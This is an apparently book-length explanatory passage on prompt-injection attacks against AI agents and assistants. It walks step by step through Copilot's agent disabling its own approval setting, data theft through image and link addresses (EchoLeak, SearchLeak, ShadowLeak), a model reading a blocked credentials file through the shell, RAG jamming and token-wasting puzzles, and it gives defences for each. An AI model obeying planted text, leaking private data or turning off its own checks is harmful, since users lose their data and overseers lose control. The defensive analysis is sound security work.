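A coding agent has to run commands to install software, compile programs and test its changes. Its developer therefore can't treat every command as a fault, and relies on a sandbox or user approval instead. An attacker can try to get a harmful command approved, but turning off the approval requirement may be easier.

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how this worked in 2025. Copilot's agent in the code editor Visual Studio Code could edit the files of the project it was working on. One of these files, `settings.json`, held a setting that determined whether the agent needed the user's approval. The attack went like this:

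1. Planted text enters the context window with something the agent reads during its work.
2. The model outputs a call to the file-editing tool, which changes the setting so that the agent no longer needs approval.
3. The editor saves the file as it would any other edit.
4. The model outputs a shell command, and the editor runs it on the developer's computer without asking.

Copilot's check on shell commands did not cover the edit that disabled it. As with Hardy's compiler and the billing file, a permission granted for one purpose also covered something else. Copilot was allowed to edit the project because the code was there, but the project also contained the setting that limited Copilot. Embrace The Red had found the same pattern in another coding agent, Amp, and recommends looking for it in any agent that can write files. The fix is to prevent the agent from changing its own security settings,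 or at least to require approval for such changes.

The flaw's official record is MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), under the number CVE-2025-53773. It lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12, and rates the severity at 7.8 out of 10. "Remote" in the title refers to the attacker, who can be anywhere, while "locally" in the description refers to the code, which runs through software on the victim's computer. The rating assumes that the victim has to do something first. The day after the record appeared, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

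GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin also tested planted text against Copilot in Visual Studio Code. According to The Stack, he found that Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant of the models he tried, but he could still trick it reliably. He concluded that users would have to keep watching what the agent did. Newer models have replaced Claude Sonnet 4, but his finding shows why the approval setting was so important at the time.

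An approval step also has to come before the action runs. In a 2026 case involving Manus, a general-purpose agent, content from an email ran before the warning appeared. A warning that late can tell the user about an attack but can't prevent it. The program has to stop, show the user the exact action and wait for an answer.

Copilot's check came before the command, but the agent had already changed the setting that the check depended on. A similar problem would occur if a user approved a script and the agent then edited it before running it. Programmers have long known this problem from other software, where one program checks a file and another replaces it before the first program uses it. The usual remedy is to make sure the program uses exactly what it checked.

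### Build and review pipelines

Many software projects have a pipeline, a set of scripts that starts automatically when someone reports a bug or proposes a change to the code. The scripts run on a temporary machine, where they build the program, test it and sometimes publish a new version. They need credentials to do this, such as an access key for changing the code or uploading a release to the site people install it from. Some projects have added agents to their pipelines to sort bug reports and review proposed changes.

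Suppose a project makes an app for identifying birds. The project's pipeline starts an agent for every new fault report to add a label, such as "crash" or "spelling". A stranger reports that the app has confused a robin with a wren, and the description includes a line telling AI assistants to print today's date. The agent puts the whole report into the model's prompt. The model outputs a shell command that prints the date, and the pipeline's machine runs it.

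Printing the date is harmless, but another command could read any credentials on that machine. The stranger could not have logged in to the machine or changed the project's code themselves, but by filing a report, which anyone may do, they started a job that runs on the machine and can change the code.

Each decision behind this pipeline may have seemed reasonable. The project accepts reports from the public so that people can tell it about faults. The agent has a shell because it also reviews code, and the access key is there because another script uses it to publish releases. Nobody checked whether a job that a stranger can start should have the project's own permissions.

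A pipeline gives an attacker two advantages over a developer's computer. The job usually runs unattended, so nobody is there to answer an approval prompt. An attacker who obtains a publishing key can also reach everyone who installs the project's software, which is why the 2026 incident involving the package of Cline, a coding agent, concerned people beyond its developers.

Pipelines had a simpler version of this problem before they included language models. A script that pastes the title of a fault report into a shell command will run part of the title as code if it contains certain characters. A programmer can fix this by passing the title separately from the command, as with the document converter. When an agent reads the title and then decides which command to run, there is no fixed command to keep the title separate from.

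The bird project could still split the work between an agent and an ordinary script. The agent would read the report and output only a label, with no access to a shell or credentials. The script would apply the label only if it was on the project's list. An attacker could still get a crash labelled as a spelling mistake, but could not run a command. The calculator needed the same kind of check, which accepts only a small set of harmless outputs. Code review is harder to restrict this way, because the agent's comments can say almost anything and the agent may need to run the code it is reviewing.

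### Are these new kinds of flaw?

In most of these examples, a program makes the old mistake of trusting text that it should have checked. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) asked whether software built around language models has also produced new kinds of mistake. They collected 295 security advisories published by GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026 that mentioned language models or related tools. Each advisory describes a flaw in an open-source package and normally classifies it using CWE, a catalogue of types of software weakness.

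They found no new type of weakness in the code. Code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds stored data in a way that can run code hidden inside it, are all much older than chatbots. Code injection was the most common label, with 24 occurrences, and the other two had 22 each.

This result depends partly on the classification. People who file advisories choose labels from an existing catalogue, so an unfamiliar flaw will probably get a familiar label. In its record for the Copilot flaw, for example, MITRE lists command injection but doesn't mention that the agent could turn off its own approval setting. A developer who read only the label might check how the program builds its commands and overlook the settings file.

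Shifat and colleagues therefore classified a random sample of 100 advisories a second time. They used the ten risk categories for language-model applications that OWASP, a software security non-profit, published in 2025. The OWASP categories describe how a system is exposed, whereas CWE describes the fault in its code. Two researchers labelled every advisory independently and largely agreed. 37 of the advisories received more than one label.

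| OWASP category | What it covers | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Compromised models, data, tools or software components | 44 |
| Excessive agency | Too much autonomy or too many permissions | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Input that manipulates the model's behaviour or output | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Exposure of private or confidential data | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that exhausts resources or runs up costs | 17 |
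| Improper output handling | Use of the model's output without checking it | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | Tampering with the data a model learns from or searches | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical indexes for searching text | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | Exposure of sensitive instructions given to the model | 0 |
| Misinformation | False output that appears credible | 0 |

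The researchers applied the supply chain label broadly, including to packages with an ordinary coding mistake that other software could inherit, so the 44% figure doesn't show how many packages attackers had tampered with. The label most often appeared together with a form of command injection.

The overlaps between labels reveal more about how attacks reach running code. Of the 18 advisories involving prompt injection, ten also involved improper output handling, ten involved excessive agency, and seven had all three labels. In one of those seven, the attacker's text influenced the arguments the model gave to a tool, and the system passed them unchecked to something that could execute commands. The document converter follows the same sequence.

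The study covers only flaws disclosed through GitHub, which the researchers selected by keyword. About an eighth of the 295 advisories concerned packages with little connection to language models, but the researchers left these out of the sample of 100.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. They asked whether an attacker could exploit the flaw without the model doing anything. For example, if a library runs malicious code while loading a model file, it does so before the model generates any output, so the flaw would be the same in any software that loads files unsafely.

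They started with 2,888 recorded flaws in 230 open-source components used in AI. Five security researchers read through the records and kept 116 for a dataset called LiLCVE. In 41 of these, the attack needed the model to act. The other 75 were in software that uses language models, but an attacker could exploit them without the model. The 41 fall into five groups:

| What happens to the model's output | Flaws |
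|---|---|
| A program runs it as code or as a formula | 20 |
| A database runs it as a query | 7 |
| It chooses a tool or supplies the tool's arguments | 7 |
| A web page or other interface displays it unsafely | 4 |
| A program misreads its structure or sends it to the wrong function | 3 |

The largest group includes a calculator in LangChain that worked much like the invented one above. By CWE label, about two thirds of the 41 are forms of injection, so Ma and colleagues agree with Shifat and colleagues that the coding mistakes are familiar. They differ on how often the model is involved. Ma and colleagues found it necessary in 41 of the 116 flaws in LiLCVE, or only 1.4% of the 2,888 they started with. They also cite an earlier dataset in which it was necessary in 11 of 1,229. Readers can therefore learn very little about prompt injection from a count of vulnerabilities in "AI software".

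The 41 flaws were also more severe than other flaws in language-model software, and 51% had the highest rating, "critical". The paper's abstract puts this share 15.5% above that of the other flaws, but the body puts it 28.8% above, so the size of the difference is unclear. Nearly half of the 41 let an attacker run code, and such flaws usually get high ratings in any software, so the difference does not show that involving a model makes a flaw worse.

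Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that was already unsafe, rather than creating the flaw itself. They built a ticket-selling website in which an agent could make web requests from the server, then tried five attack scenarios with seven models. Success rates varied substantially between models, although the website was the same. This supports their view that the flaw is in the application, and that the model affects how easily an attacker can exploit it. However, they left out attacks in which the application runs code written by the model, which are the hardest to fit into their account.

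The old fixes still work for the document converter, where the model supplies a value and the developer controls the command, but not for the job site, where the product depends on the model writing the whole command. The model wrote the code or the query in 27 of the 41 flaws Ma and colleagues reported. Those flaws are of a known type, but developers can remove them only by changing what the product does or limiting what the resulting command can reach.

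Ma and colleagues found some evidence for this when they tested five automatic repair agents, each running on four models, on the flaws in LiLCVE. The agents' success rate was on average 10.8% lower than on conventional flaws. Sixteen of the 20 combinations repaired no flaws in at least one of three groups: database queries, tool use and unsafe display. These groups contain only 18 flaws in total, so a score of zero in one of them is weak evidence. The way the repairs failed is more informative. On average, 72.3% of the agents' patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. For example, a patch that blocks all generated code would make the calculator secure but unable to calculate.

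## How private data is found and sent out

An attacker who can run commands on a computer can usually copy its files. But planted text can also make an assistant that cannot run code send private data to an attacker, because the assistant's normal work includes reading private data and contacting other computers.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set out three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

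- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate outward that could carry the data

Ana's email assistant meets all three conditions, since her inbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the assistant can send mail. Other users assemble the same combination from separate tools. A tool for searching company files and a tool for reading web pages are each fairly safe alone, but an agent with both can read a stranger's instruction on a page, find a file and send its contents away. Willison warns that the Model Context Protocol encourages such combinations. Sometimes a single server meets all three conditions. GitHub's own server for the protocol could read issues that anyone could file, open private repositories, and propose code changes that exposed what it had found there.

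Willison lists attacks of this kind on more than a dozen products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel used to send data out. No vendor can do this for tools that users combine themselves.

An agent nearly always holds some private data. *Takedown* (2025), a study of coding agents, describes one whose context window included by default details of the user's system and project and the contents of any open files. An attacker could steal this data without making the agent search for it.

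The attacker also has to get an instruction into the agent's context window. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, considers this condition hard to remove because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. In August 2025 the security firm Zenity Labs showed that a customer's support email could become a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking work, and reach a developer's coding agent from there. Cursor, the agent's maker, advised users to connect only tools that read trusted content. Willison regards the outward channel as generally the easiest condition to remove. If an agent can only display its answer to the user, nobody else sees the data.

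Each condition is therefore necessary for theft, but other harms need fewer of them.

| Harm | Private data | Untrusted content | Outward communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives its user a false summary | | Needed | |
| The agent runs the attacker's command | | Needed | |
| The assistant sends phishing links to the user's colleagues | | Needed | Needed |
| The attacker obtains the user's data | Needed | Needed | Needed |

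Microsoft (2025) gives the phishing and command cases as examples of unintended actions. The phishing message is convincing because it comes from the user's own account, so it passes the standard checks for forged senders. The attack that changed another user's email address on the job site also needed no outward channel, only permission to write to the database. A developer who removes only the outward channel prevents theft, but strangers can still direct the agent.

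The model can search for valuable data, so the attacker does not need to know where it is. Models often refuse a plain request to steal credentials, so the planted text in the Jira attack gave an access token an innocent name and described it by the characters it begins with. In a November 2025 demonstration against Antigravity, Google's coding tool, the file-reading tools blocked access to a file containing the user's cloud credentials, but the model got around this by reading the file with a shell command.

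### An agent with company files and web access

Willison writes that an attacker can "easily trick" an agent that meets all three conditions. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, measured how easily. The researchers, from the University of Augsburg and the companies Smart Labs AI and Research Open Hippo, built an agent with two tools. One searched a company's knowledge base, which held a secret about a fictional Project Alpha, and the other fetched web pages. Each test went like this:

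1. The user asks the agent to summarise a blog post.
2. The agent fetches the post, which contains part of a Wikipedia article and, in white text on a white background, instructions for the agent.
3. If the model follows them, it looks up the secret in the knowledge base.
4. It adds the secret to the end of a web address on the attacker's server and fetches that address.
5. The server records the request, including the secret.

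The researchers used 89 attack templates, several based on texts that had been public since 2023. They tried each template in its original form and in 11 altered forms, such as a shorter version, a Hindi translation, an encoded version and one with invisible characters. They ran each of the resulting 1,068 versions once on each of 28 models. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Attempts in which the secret reached the attacker |
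|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Mercury | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 nano, gpt-oss-120b and three small models from Amazon and Google | 0.0% |

Fifteen of the 28 models revealed the secret in under 2% of attempts, and Grok 4 accounted for about a third of successful attempts. Even when the three conditions are met, theft succeeds only if the model complies.

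Rall and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its resistance to the attack. They credit the providers' training, pointing to OpenAI's practice of teaching models to rank instructions by source, but they did not test this explanation. They also counted only completed thefts, so a model too weak to carry out the instructions in sequence would score as well as one that recognised the attack.

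Disguising the instructions made the attack less successful. The original templates worked in more than 12% of attempts across all models, as did versions with display control codes added at the front. No model could follow instructions written in binary. The percentages in the table average over all 12 forms, including ones the models could barely read, so they understate how well a plainly worded attack worked. A disguise would be more useful against an agent with a filter, which this one didn't have.

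A real attacker could also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. But the researchers sent the agent straight to the malicious page, whereas an attacker would first have to get that page into the search results. Newer models have replaced most of those in the study, so the rates describe agents from 2025.

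### The ways out

The theft in that experiment depended on how web addresses work. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that requesting a web address sends the full address to the site, which commonly records it in a log. If the requested address is on a stranger's site and ends with "dentist-thursday", the site's owner can read in the log when Ana is seeing her dentist, even if no such page exists.

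Images can trigger such requests without any tool call. Models usually format their replies in Markdown, a simple text notation that can include an image by giving its address. When the reply appears, the user's browser fetches the image automatically. Developers can easily overlook this because the model has only written text, so the user has no action to approve. In a January 2026 case, an email planted in a user's inbox made the assistant Superhuman AI send the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's Google Form in this way.

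A link in a reply can also send data out, but normally only if the user clicks on it. The user sees the link's text and may not check the address behind it. The security firm PromptArmor points out that messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack fetch previews of links, so the data can leave as soon as the agent replies, without a click.

An agent can also make web requests itself. Developers tend to think of fetching a page as reading, and may let the agent do it freely. *Takedown* found that the coding agent with open files in its context window also had a fetch tool that needed no approval. The Record reported on ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. White text in an email told the agent to find the employee's name and address in the inbox, then open what looked like a public employee directory but was the attacker's server. The researchers behind the attack said the theft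 left no evidence at the network level, so a business customer would have had almost no chance of detecting it.

One defence is to stop the agent from opening addresses the model has composed. OpenAI's agents automatically fetch an address only if a separate web crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already recorded that exact address. An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain data from that conversation. If the crawler hasn't recorded the address, the agent tries another site or the user gets a warning.

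But an agent can also reveal information by choosing between existing addresses. Anthropic's Claude could open an address if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or a page Claude had already fetched linked to it. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got round this restriction with a website that had a page for each letter of the alphabet and further pages beneath each one. Claude read planted text saying that it had to find its user's profile by going through the site letter by letter. The order in which Claude visited the pages spelled out the user's name, home city and employer.

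Each request to one of 26 pages can send one letter, or log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, so an eight-letter name takes eight requests. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by stopping Claude from following links in pages it had fetched. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* proposes that OpenAI's system also prevent an agent from requesting the same address repeatedly in one session. This would make it harder to use a fixed set of addresses as an alphabet, though some data could still get out.

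A developer might require approval for any email to an outsider, but an agent can also leak data through email to its own user, who is entitled to see it. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send its user email without approval. Willison explained in May 2026 that a planted instruction could make the agent include an external image in such an email. When the user opened the message, the request for the image carried the data to the attacker. That data could include links that let anyone who had them download the user's files.

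An agent can also leave data somewhere the attacker can read it. In a June 2025 demonstration against Atlassian's Model Context Protocol server, an outsider filed a support ticket containing instructions. When an employee used an agent on the ticket, the agent could put internal data in a reply that the outsider could see. The attack uses the tool for its intended purpose, replying to tickets, and involves no unfamiliar website. Willison recommends that a person confirm any reply an attacker might see.

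Looking up a domain name can leak data before a computer connects to a website. The computer must first get the site's numerical address from the domain name system, the internet's directory. The owner of a domain can run the server that handles lookups for every name under it. If the name contains private data, the lookup delivers that data to the server, even if a firewall then blocks the connection to the site. This is easy to miss because software does the lookup in the background. Microsoft mentions the subdomain, the part of a name before the main domain, as one place to put stolen data in an image address, but gives no example of a theft that relied on the lookup alone.

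Microsoft also describes covert channels, which leak data without sending the attacker any text. The agent can reveal one bit by either making or not making a tool call that has any effect the attacker can observe. Stealing a document this way would be slow, but a single bit could reveal whether a company has accepted an offer.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using text it retrieves from their mail, files and chats. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but anyone can email them. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found a way to steal data through Copilot with one email and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the attack became public on 11 June under the name EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025)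 gives the researchers' account.

Suppose an employee, Ben, asks Copilot how much parental leave he can take. The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker has already sent Ben an email. Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions let it through because the text seemed to address its human reader and never mentioned an AI.
2. Copilot searches for text about leave. The email repeats its instructions under headings on several common workplace topics, including leave, so part of it enters the context window along with the company's own documents.
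3. Following the instructions, the model takes the most sensitive information in the context window and adds it to a web address.
4. Copilot removes links to outside websites from its replies, but the filter misses a less common Markdown format, in which the address appears on a separate line.
5. The model uses the same format for an image, so Ben's browser tries to load it without a click.
6. The browser accepts images only from sites on a list set by Microsoft. One of them belongs to Microsoft Teams and runs a service that fetches content from other addresses. The image address points to this service, which passes the request, including the data, to the attacker's server.

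The repeated headings solved a problem for the attacker, who could not know what Ben would ask. Many retrieval systems turn each passage and each question into a vector, a long list of numbers, and look for passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the question's. For a question q and a passage p, a common measure is

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

which approaches 1 as the directions converge. An email that forms a single passage will match only questions close to its own subject. A long email that the system splits into passages on different subjects will match many more. Copilot's retrieval method is not public, so the researchers only assumed that it worked roughly like this, but Copilot did retrieve their email in response to questions on various topics.

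The researchers developed the attack in stages. When they used only the overlooked link format, the user had to click a link. They then relayed an image request through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, but the user first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. Using Teams instead removed that requirement too. The attacker's email also included an instruction not to mention it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer did not cite it as a source.

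Ravia calls the third step an "LLM scope violation", in which external text makes the model use an organisation's internal data. He considers this the core of the attack and a new pattern that needs its own defences. His company sells such defences. Willison (2025), in a post on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, sees no need for the term, because models have never been able to take into account where their text came from. By that view, the third step is ordinary prompt injection, and the unusual part of EchoLeak is how the data was sent out.

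Each link in the chain has a possible fix.

| Link in the chain | Fix |
|---|---|
| An outsider's email helps answer a question about internal matters | Use only internal sources unless the user asks for outside mail |
| The classifier misses the instructions | Train it on more varied examples, and don't rely on it alone |
| The model adds private data to an address | Keep outside text and private data apart, or label the data so that the program can block its use |
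| The filter misses one link format | Allow only a small set of Markdown features, and remove outside addresses in every format |
| The browser loads the image | Block images from outside the company's own servers |
| The Teams service relays the request | Remove such services from the list of permitted sites, or prevent them from contacting unknown servers |
| The reply doesn't cite the email | Have the program, not the model, list the sources it retrieved |

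Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, propose versions of most of these and present a table of which defences would stop which parts of the attack. The table is an informed estimate, because they state in their limitations section that they ran no experiments, although one sentence in the paper attributes the results to "our tests".

Fixing the classifier is the least reliable defence, because an attacker can always reword the email. Ravia adds that there are few good examples of real attacks for training classifiers. Blocking the image or the relay would have stopped the automatic theft whatever the email contained, but Ben could still have clicked the link, so the filter needed fixing as well. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft has begun removing such links and embedded images from outside content. Its patches also reportedly added options to exclude outside communications from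 Copilot's answers in some contexts.

EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and nobody has reported a real attack that used it. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Three days after the disclosure, an assessment by the US agency CISA, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), listed no exploitation. This is reasonable evidence, but much of it depends on Microsoft, which ran the servers involved. Victims could hardly have reported an attack themselves, because they would have seen only an answer with, at most, a broken image.

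Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, classes this score as critical. The US National Vulnerability Database rates the flaw 7.5, or "high", according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The lower score is also based on an attack that needs no login or user action, but it counts only the loss of confidentiality.

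Researchers had been demonstrating data theft by prompt injection on public AI products for two years before EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first known use of prompt injection to take data from an AI system in production is therefore too broad. Ravia argues more narrowly that in the earlier attacks, either the user had to direct the chatbot to the malicious content or the attacker could obtain only certain data.

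### SearchLeak

A year later, another security firm, Varonis, found a second way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches an employee's mail, calendar and company files. The user had to click one link to a real Microsoft website.

The instructions were in the link. The address of a search page often includes the words to search for, so that people can save or share a search. Copilot treated those words as a prompt and acted on them as soon as the page opened. In Varonis' example, the instructions told Copilot to find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. Subject lines can be valuable because some services put login codes in them.

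Microsoft's safeguard against such images converted any formatting code in Copilot's reply into plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The reply appeared on the screen piece by piece, and the browser requested the image as soon as its code arrived, so the data was sent before the safeguard ran.

The browser blocked images from unknown sites, so the request went through Bing, which was on the list of permitted sites. When Bing searches for pictures similar to one at a given address, its server fetches that picture. Here the address was on the attacker's server and contained the subject line, so fetching it sent the subject line to the attacker.

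SearchLeak therefore ended much like EchoLeak, with an automatically loaded image and a trusted Microsoft service that relayed the request. But the attacker's text was in a link rather than in an email or document that Copilot retrieved, so the attack was not indirect prompt injection under the usual definition. The lethal trifecta still describes it if "untrusted content" includes the words in a link.

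The difference affects which defences could work. A filter that checks retrieved emails and documents would not see the text in the link. Training the model to prioritise the user's instructions over retrieved text would not help either, because Copilot received the attacker's words as if the user had typed them. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the model mistook a web page's text for the user's, whereas here the program passed the attacker's text to the model as the user's. Copilot could instead have placed the words in the search box and waited for the user to submit them.

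Varonis had already found the same flaw in the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack it called Reprompt, and was surprised that it also worked in a product for businesses. The Next Web pointed out that links to Microsoft's own domain rarely trigger email filters. Microsoft rated SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) critical and fixed it. The numerical scores were lower, at 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Varonis mentions no victims in its account.

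In July 2025, between the two disclosures, Microsoft wrote that it looks for variants of each reported flaw and protects against the whole class. The relay through Bing was a close variant of the relay through Teams, and it still worked the following year. Varonis recommends checking every permitted site for services that fetch web addresses on request, and making each part of a reply safe before the browser displays it.

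## Denial of service, runaway cost and deletion of data

Some attackers want only to deny service, not to steal data. Greshake and colleagues listed denial of service under "availability". Retrieved content can cause it by making a model refuse to answer, making it reason for much longer than the question requires, keeping an agent busy with tool calls, or getting the agent to delete data.

### Documents that stop a system from answering

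In retrieval-augmented generation, a system retrieves passages to answer a question, as Copilot did in the EchoLeak attack. A travel site might use this design to answer questions about hotels from guest reviews. A hotel owner can't remove a bad review but can post another review. If the owner's review makes the model reply that it doesn't have enough information, readers won't hear about the bad one.

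In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) describe planting a "blocker" document that makes a model refuse to answer, which they call "jamming". They argue that this is stealthier than planting a false answer, because models often decline to answer and a reader can't fact-check a refusal.

A blocker has to be retrieved and then prevent an answer, so the researchers built it in two parts. The first part is the expected question itself, which makes the document a close match for that question. This got the blocker into the five retrieved passages more than 97% of the time, and it never came up for any of the other questions. For the second part, they compared three methods:

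- a plain instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse
- a passage written by another language model to suggest that the answer is unavailable
- a string of 50 tokens found by trial and error, with no instruction in it

In the third method, a program starts with a row of exclamation marks and swaps one token at a time for random alternatives. It asks the system the question after each swap and keeps the version whose answer comes closest to a refusal, ending with text that looks like gibberish.

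On six small open models, the gibberish stopped between 28% and 73% of the answers the system had given without it. The plain instruction worked in anywhere from under 10% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the reason given for refusing. Passages written by another model were usually the least effective.

To use the gibberish method, an attacker has to know the exact question and query the target system repeatedly. Finding one blocker took an average of 160 rounds with 32 swaps each, or about 5,000 queries. Blockers made for one model also transferred poorly, stopping at most 13% of answers on larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Blockers built directly against larger models jammed three of ten questions on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and one of ten on GPT-4o. All of these models are now old, and ten questions are too few for a reliable rate.

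Safety training may make models easier to jam. Of three models with about seven billion parameters, the one ranked most trustworthy on a safety benchmark was also the easiest to jam. Shafran and colleagues suggest that a model trained to avoid unsafe answers refuses more readily, and that the attack exploits this. Three models are weak evidence, but this explanation would account for why the benchmarks in the study failed to predict resistance to jamming.

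Filters can easily catch the gibberish. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, averaged 291 for the blockers and 16 for ordinary documents. An attacker could search for more natural wording, although the researchers didn't test this. Rewording the user's question before the search reduced jamming to 16% or less, but it can change the meaning. One rewording turned a question about the Hindu festival of Holi into Hindi, and the model answered about Passover.

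Training a model to ignore planted instructions doesn't reliably stop a blocker that contains no instructions. In a test with 20 questions on Llama-7B, gibberish meant to make the model reply "I don't know" succeeded 60% of the time without a defence. The success rate rose to 80% with StruQ, one such training method, and fell to 15% with SecAlign, another.

### Puzzles that make a model think longer

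Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer. Providers charge for these reasoning tokens but often hide them from users. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) exploited this by planting puzzles in retrieved documents. In one example, a user asked what year the first human landed on Mars. The model normally used 384 reasoning tokens, but it used 10,624 when the retrieved article contained a long planning problem. It still answered correctly that nobody has landed there, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

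Models can take longer on puzzles that people find easier. Across three models, Sudoku took an average of about 21,000 tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took about 8,900. Kumar and colleagues think that puzzles with many small, checkable steps lead a model to keep going back and trying again. The planted text must also give the model a reason to solve the puzzle without discussing it in the answer. In one version, the solution determined whether the model should include the word "true" or "false" in its reply.

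The attack made o1, an OpenAI model, use about 13 times as many reasoning tokens on one set of factual questions and 46 times as many on another. The model used a little over 7,000 tokens per question on both sets, up from about 570 on the first and 160 on the second. Accuracy barely changed.

These figures measure tokens rather than time, although Kumar and colleagues call this a slowdown attack. A model produces tokens in sequence, so longer reasoning increases the wait, though not necessarily by the same factor.

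On the second set, the attack made GPT-5 use about 2,800 extra tokens per question, which comes to under three cents at the price Kumar and colleagues give, $10 per million tokens. A service that answered a million such questions would pay about $28,000 more, and it would bear that cost itself if its users paid a flat subscription. However, the attack affects only questions that lead the system to the planted text.

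The researchers also planted puzzles in files that coding agents read. The puzzles were most effective in a skill file, which gives an agent instructions for a type of task.

| Coding agent and model | Reasoning tokens, normal | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Output tokens, normal | Output tokens, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 186 | 795 | 2,657 | 9,929 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 225 | 622 | 2,495 | 10,545 |
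| OpenCode (Kimi K2.6) | 722 | 9,175 | 182 | 389 |

All the finished programs passed their tests. OpenCode's reasoning increased 12.7-fold in these results, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 17-fold for coding agents. Claude Code appears resistant if only its reasoning is measured, but its output more than quadrupled. Kumar and colleagues explain that the agents wrote extra files to solve the puzzles.

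They also conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. But the same difference would appear if Claude Fable 5 reasoned longer about everything, even when not under attack.

Three guardrail products for detecting attacks flagged none of the planted puzzles, which contain nothing forbidden. Rewriting the retrieved text removed much or all of the extra reasoning, but accuracy fell from 60% to between 40% and 50%. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting a limit on reasoning from the user's question alone, before the model reads the retrieved text. The attacker then can't influence the limit, but a short question about a long contract may need more reasoning than the limit allows.

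### Long chains of tool calls

A planted puzzle can lengthen one reply only up to the model's output limit. An agent makes many model calls, each with its own limit, so an attacker who can prolong the loop can waste many more tokens. Earlier attacks made agents repeat pointless actions, but this often ruined the task and so revealed the attack. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) developed a version in which the user still gets the right answer.

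Their attacker controls a Model Context Protocol server. If Ana's weather tool ran on such a server, a request for Thursday's forecast would go like this:

1. The agent calls the tool, and the reply describes the forecast as a procedure with several stages.
2. Each stage requires another call containing a long list of numbers, which the model has to write out in full.
3. If the model shortens the list, the server asks for it again.
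4. After the last stage, the server returns the real forecast.

The numbers serve only to make the model write more. Across six models and two sets of tasks, the attack increased output by a factor of 66 to 658. The largest increase was on Mistral Large, from 87 tokens per request to 57,255. Llama 3.3 went from 260 to 81,830 tokens while completing 96% of its tasks, compared with 98% normally. The researchers allowed about six tool calls per request, so most of the increase came from the length of the calls, not their number.

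The attack also affected other users of the same computers. While a model writes a reply, the hardware keeps a working record of the conversation in memory. The attack raised peak use of this memory from under 1% to between 35% and 74%, and a harmless task running at the same time slowed by about half. Zhou and colleagues measured this in a simulator that handled 25 requests at once, using tasks that each needed only one tool. *Clawdrain* (2026), another study of resource attacks, notes that there is little evidence from deployed systems for the variant that arrives in third-party skill files.

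A tool can cause an agent to make unnecessary calls without misleading it. In *OverServe* (2026), a tool reported the status of updates to a directory. Its description truthfully stated that the updates progressed independently of tool calls. In each of two runs, the agent still made 42 calls, 38 of them to check the status. The total was 8.4 times the normal number, which implies about five calls without the attack. A filter that looked for false claims or suspicious commands would have found nothing in the description.

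### How the cost grows

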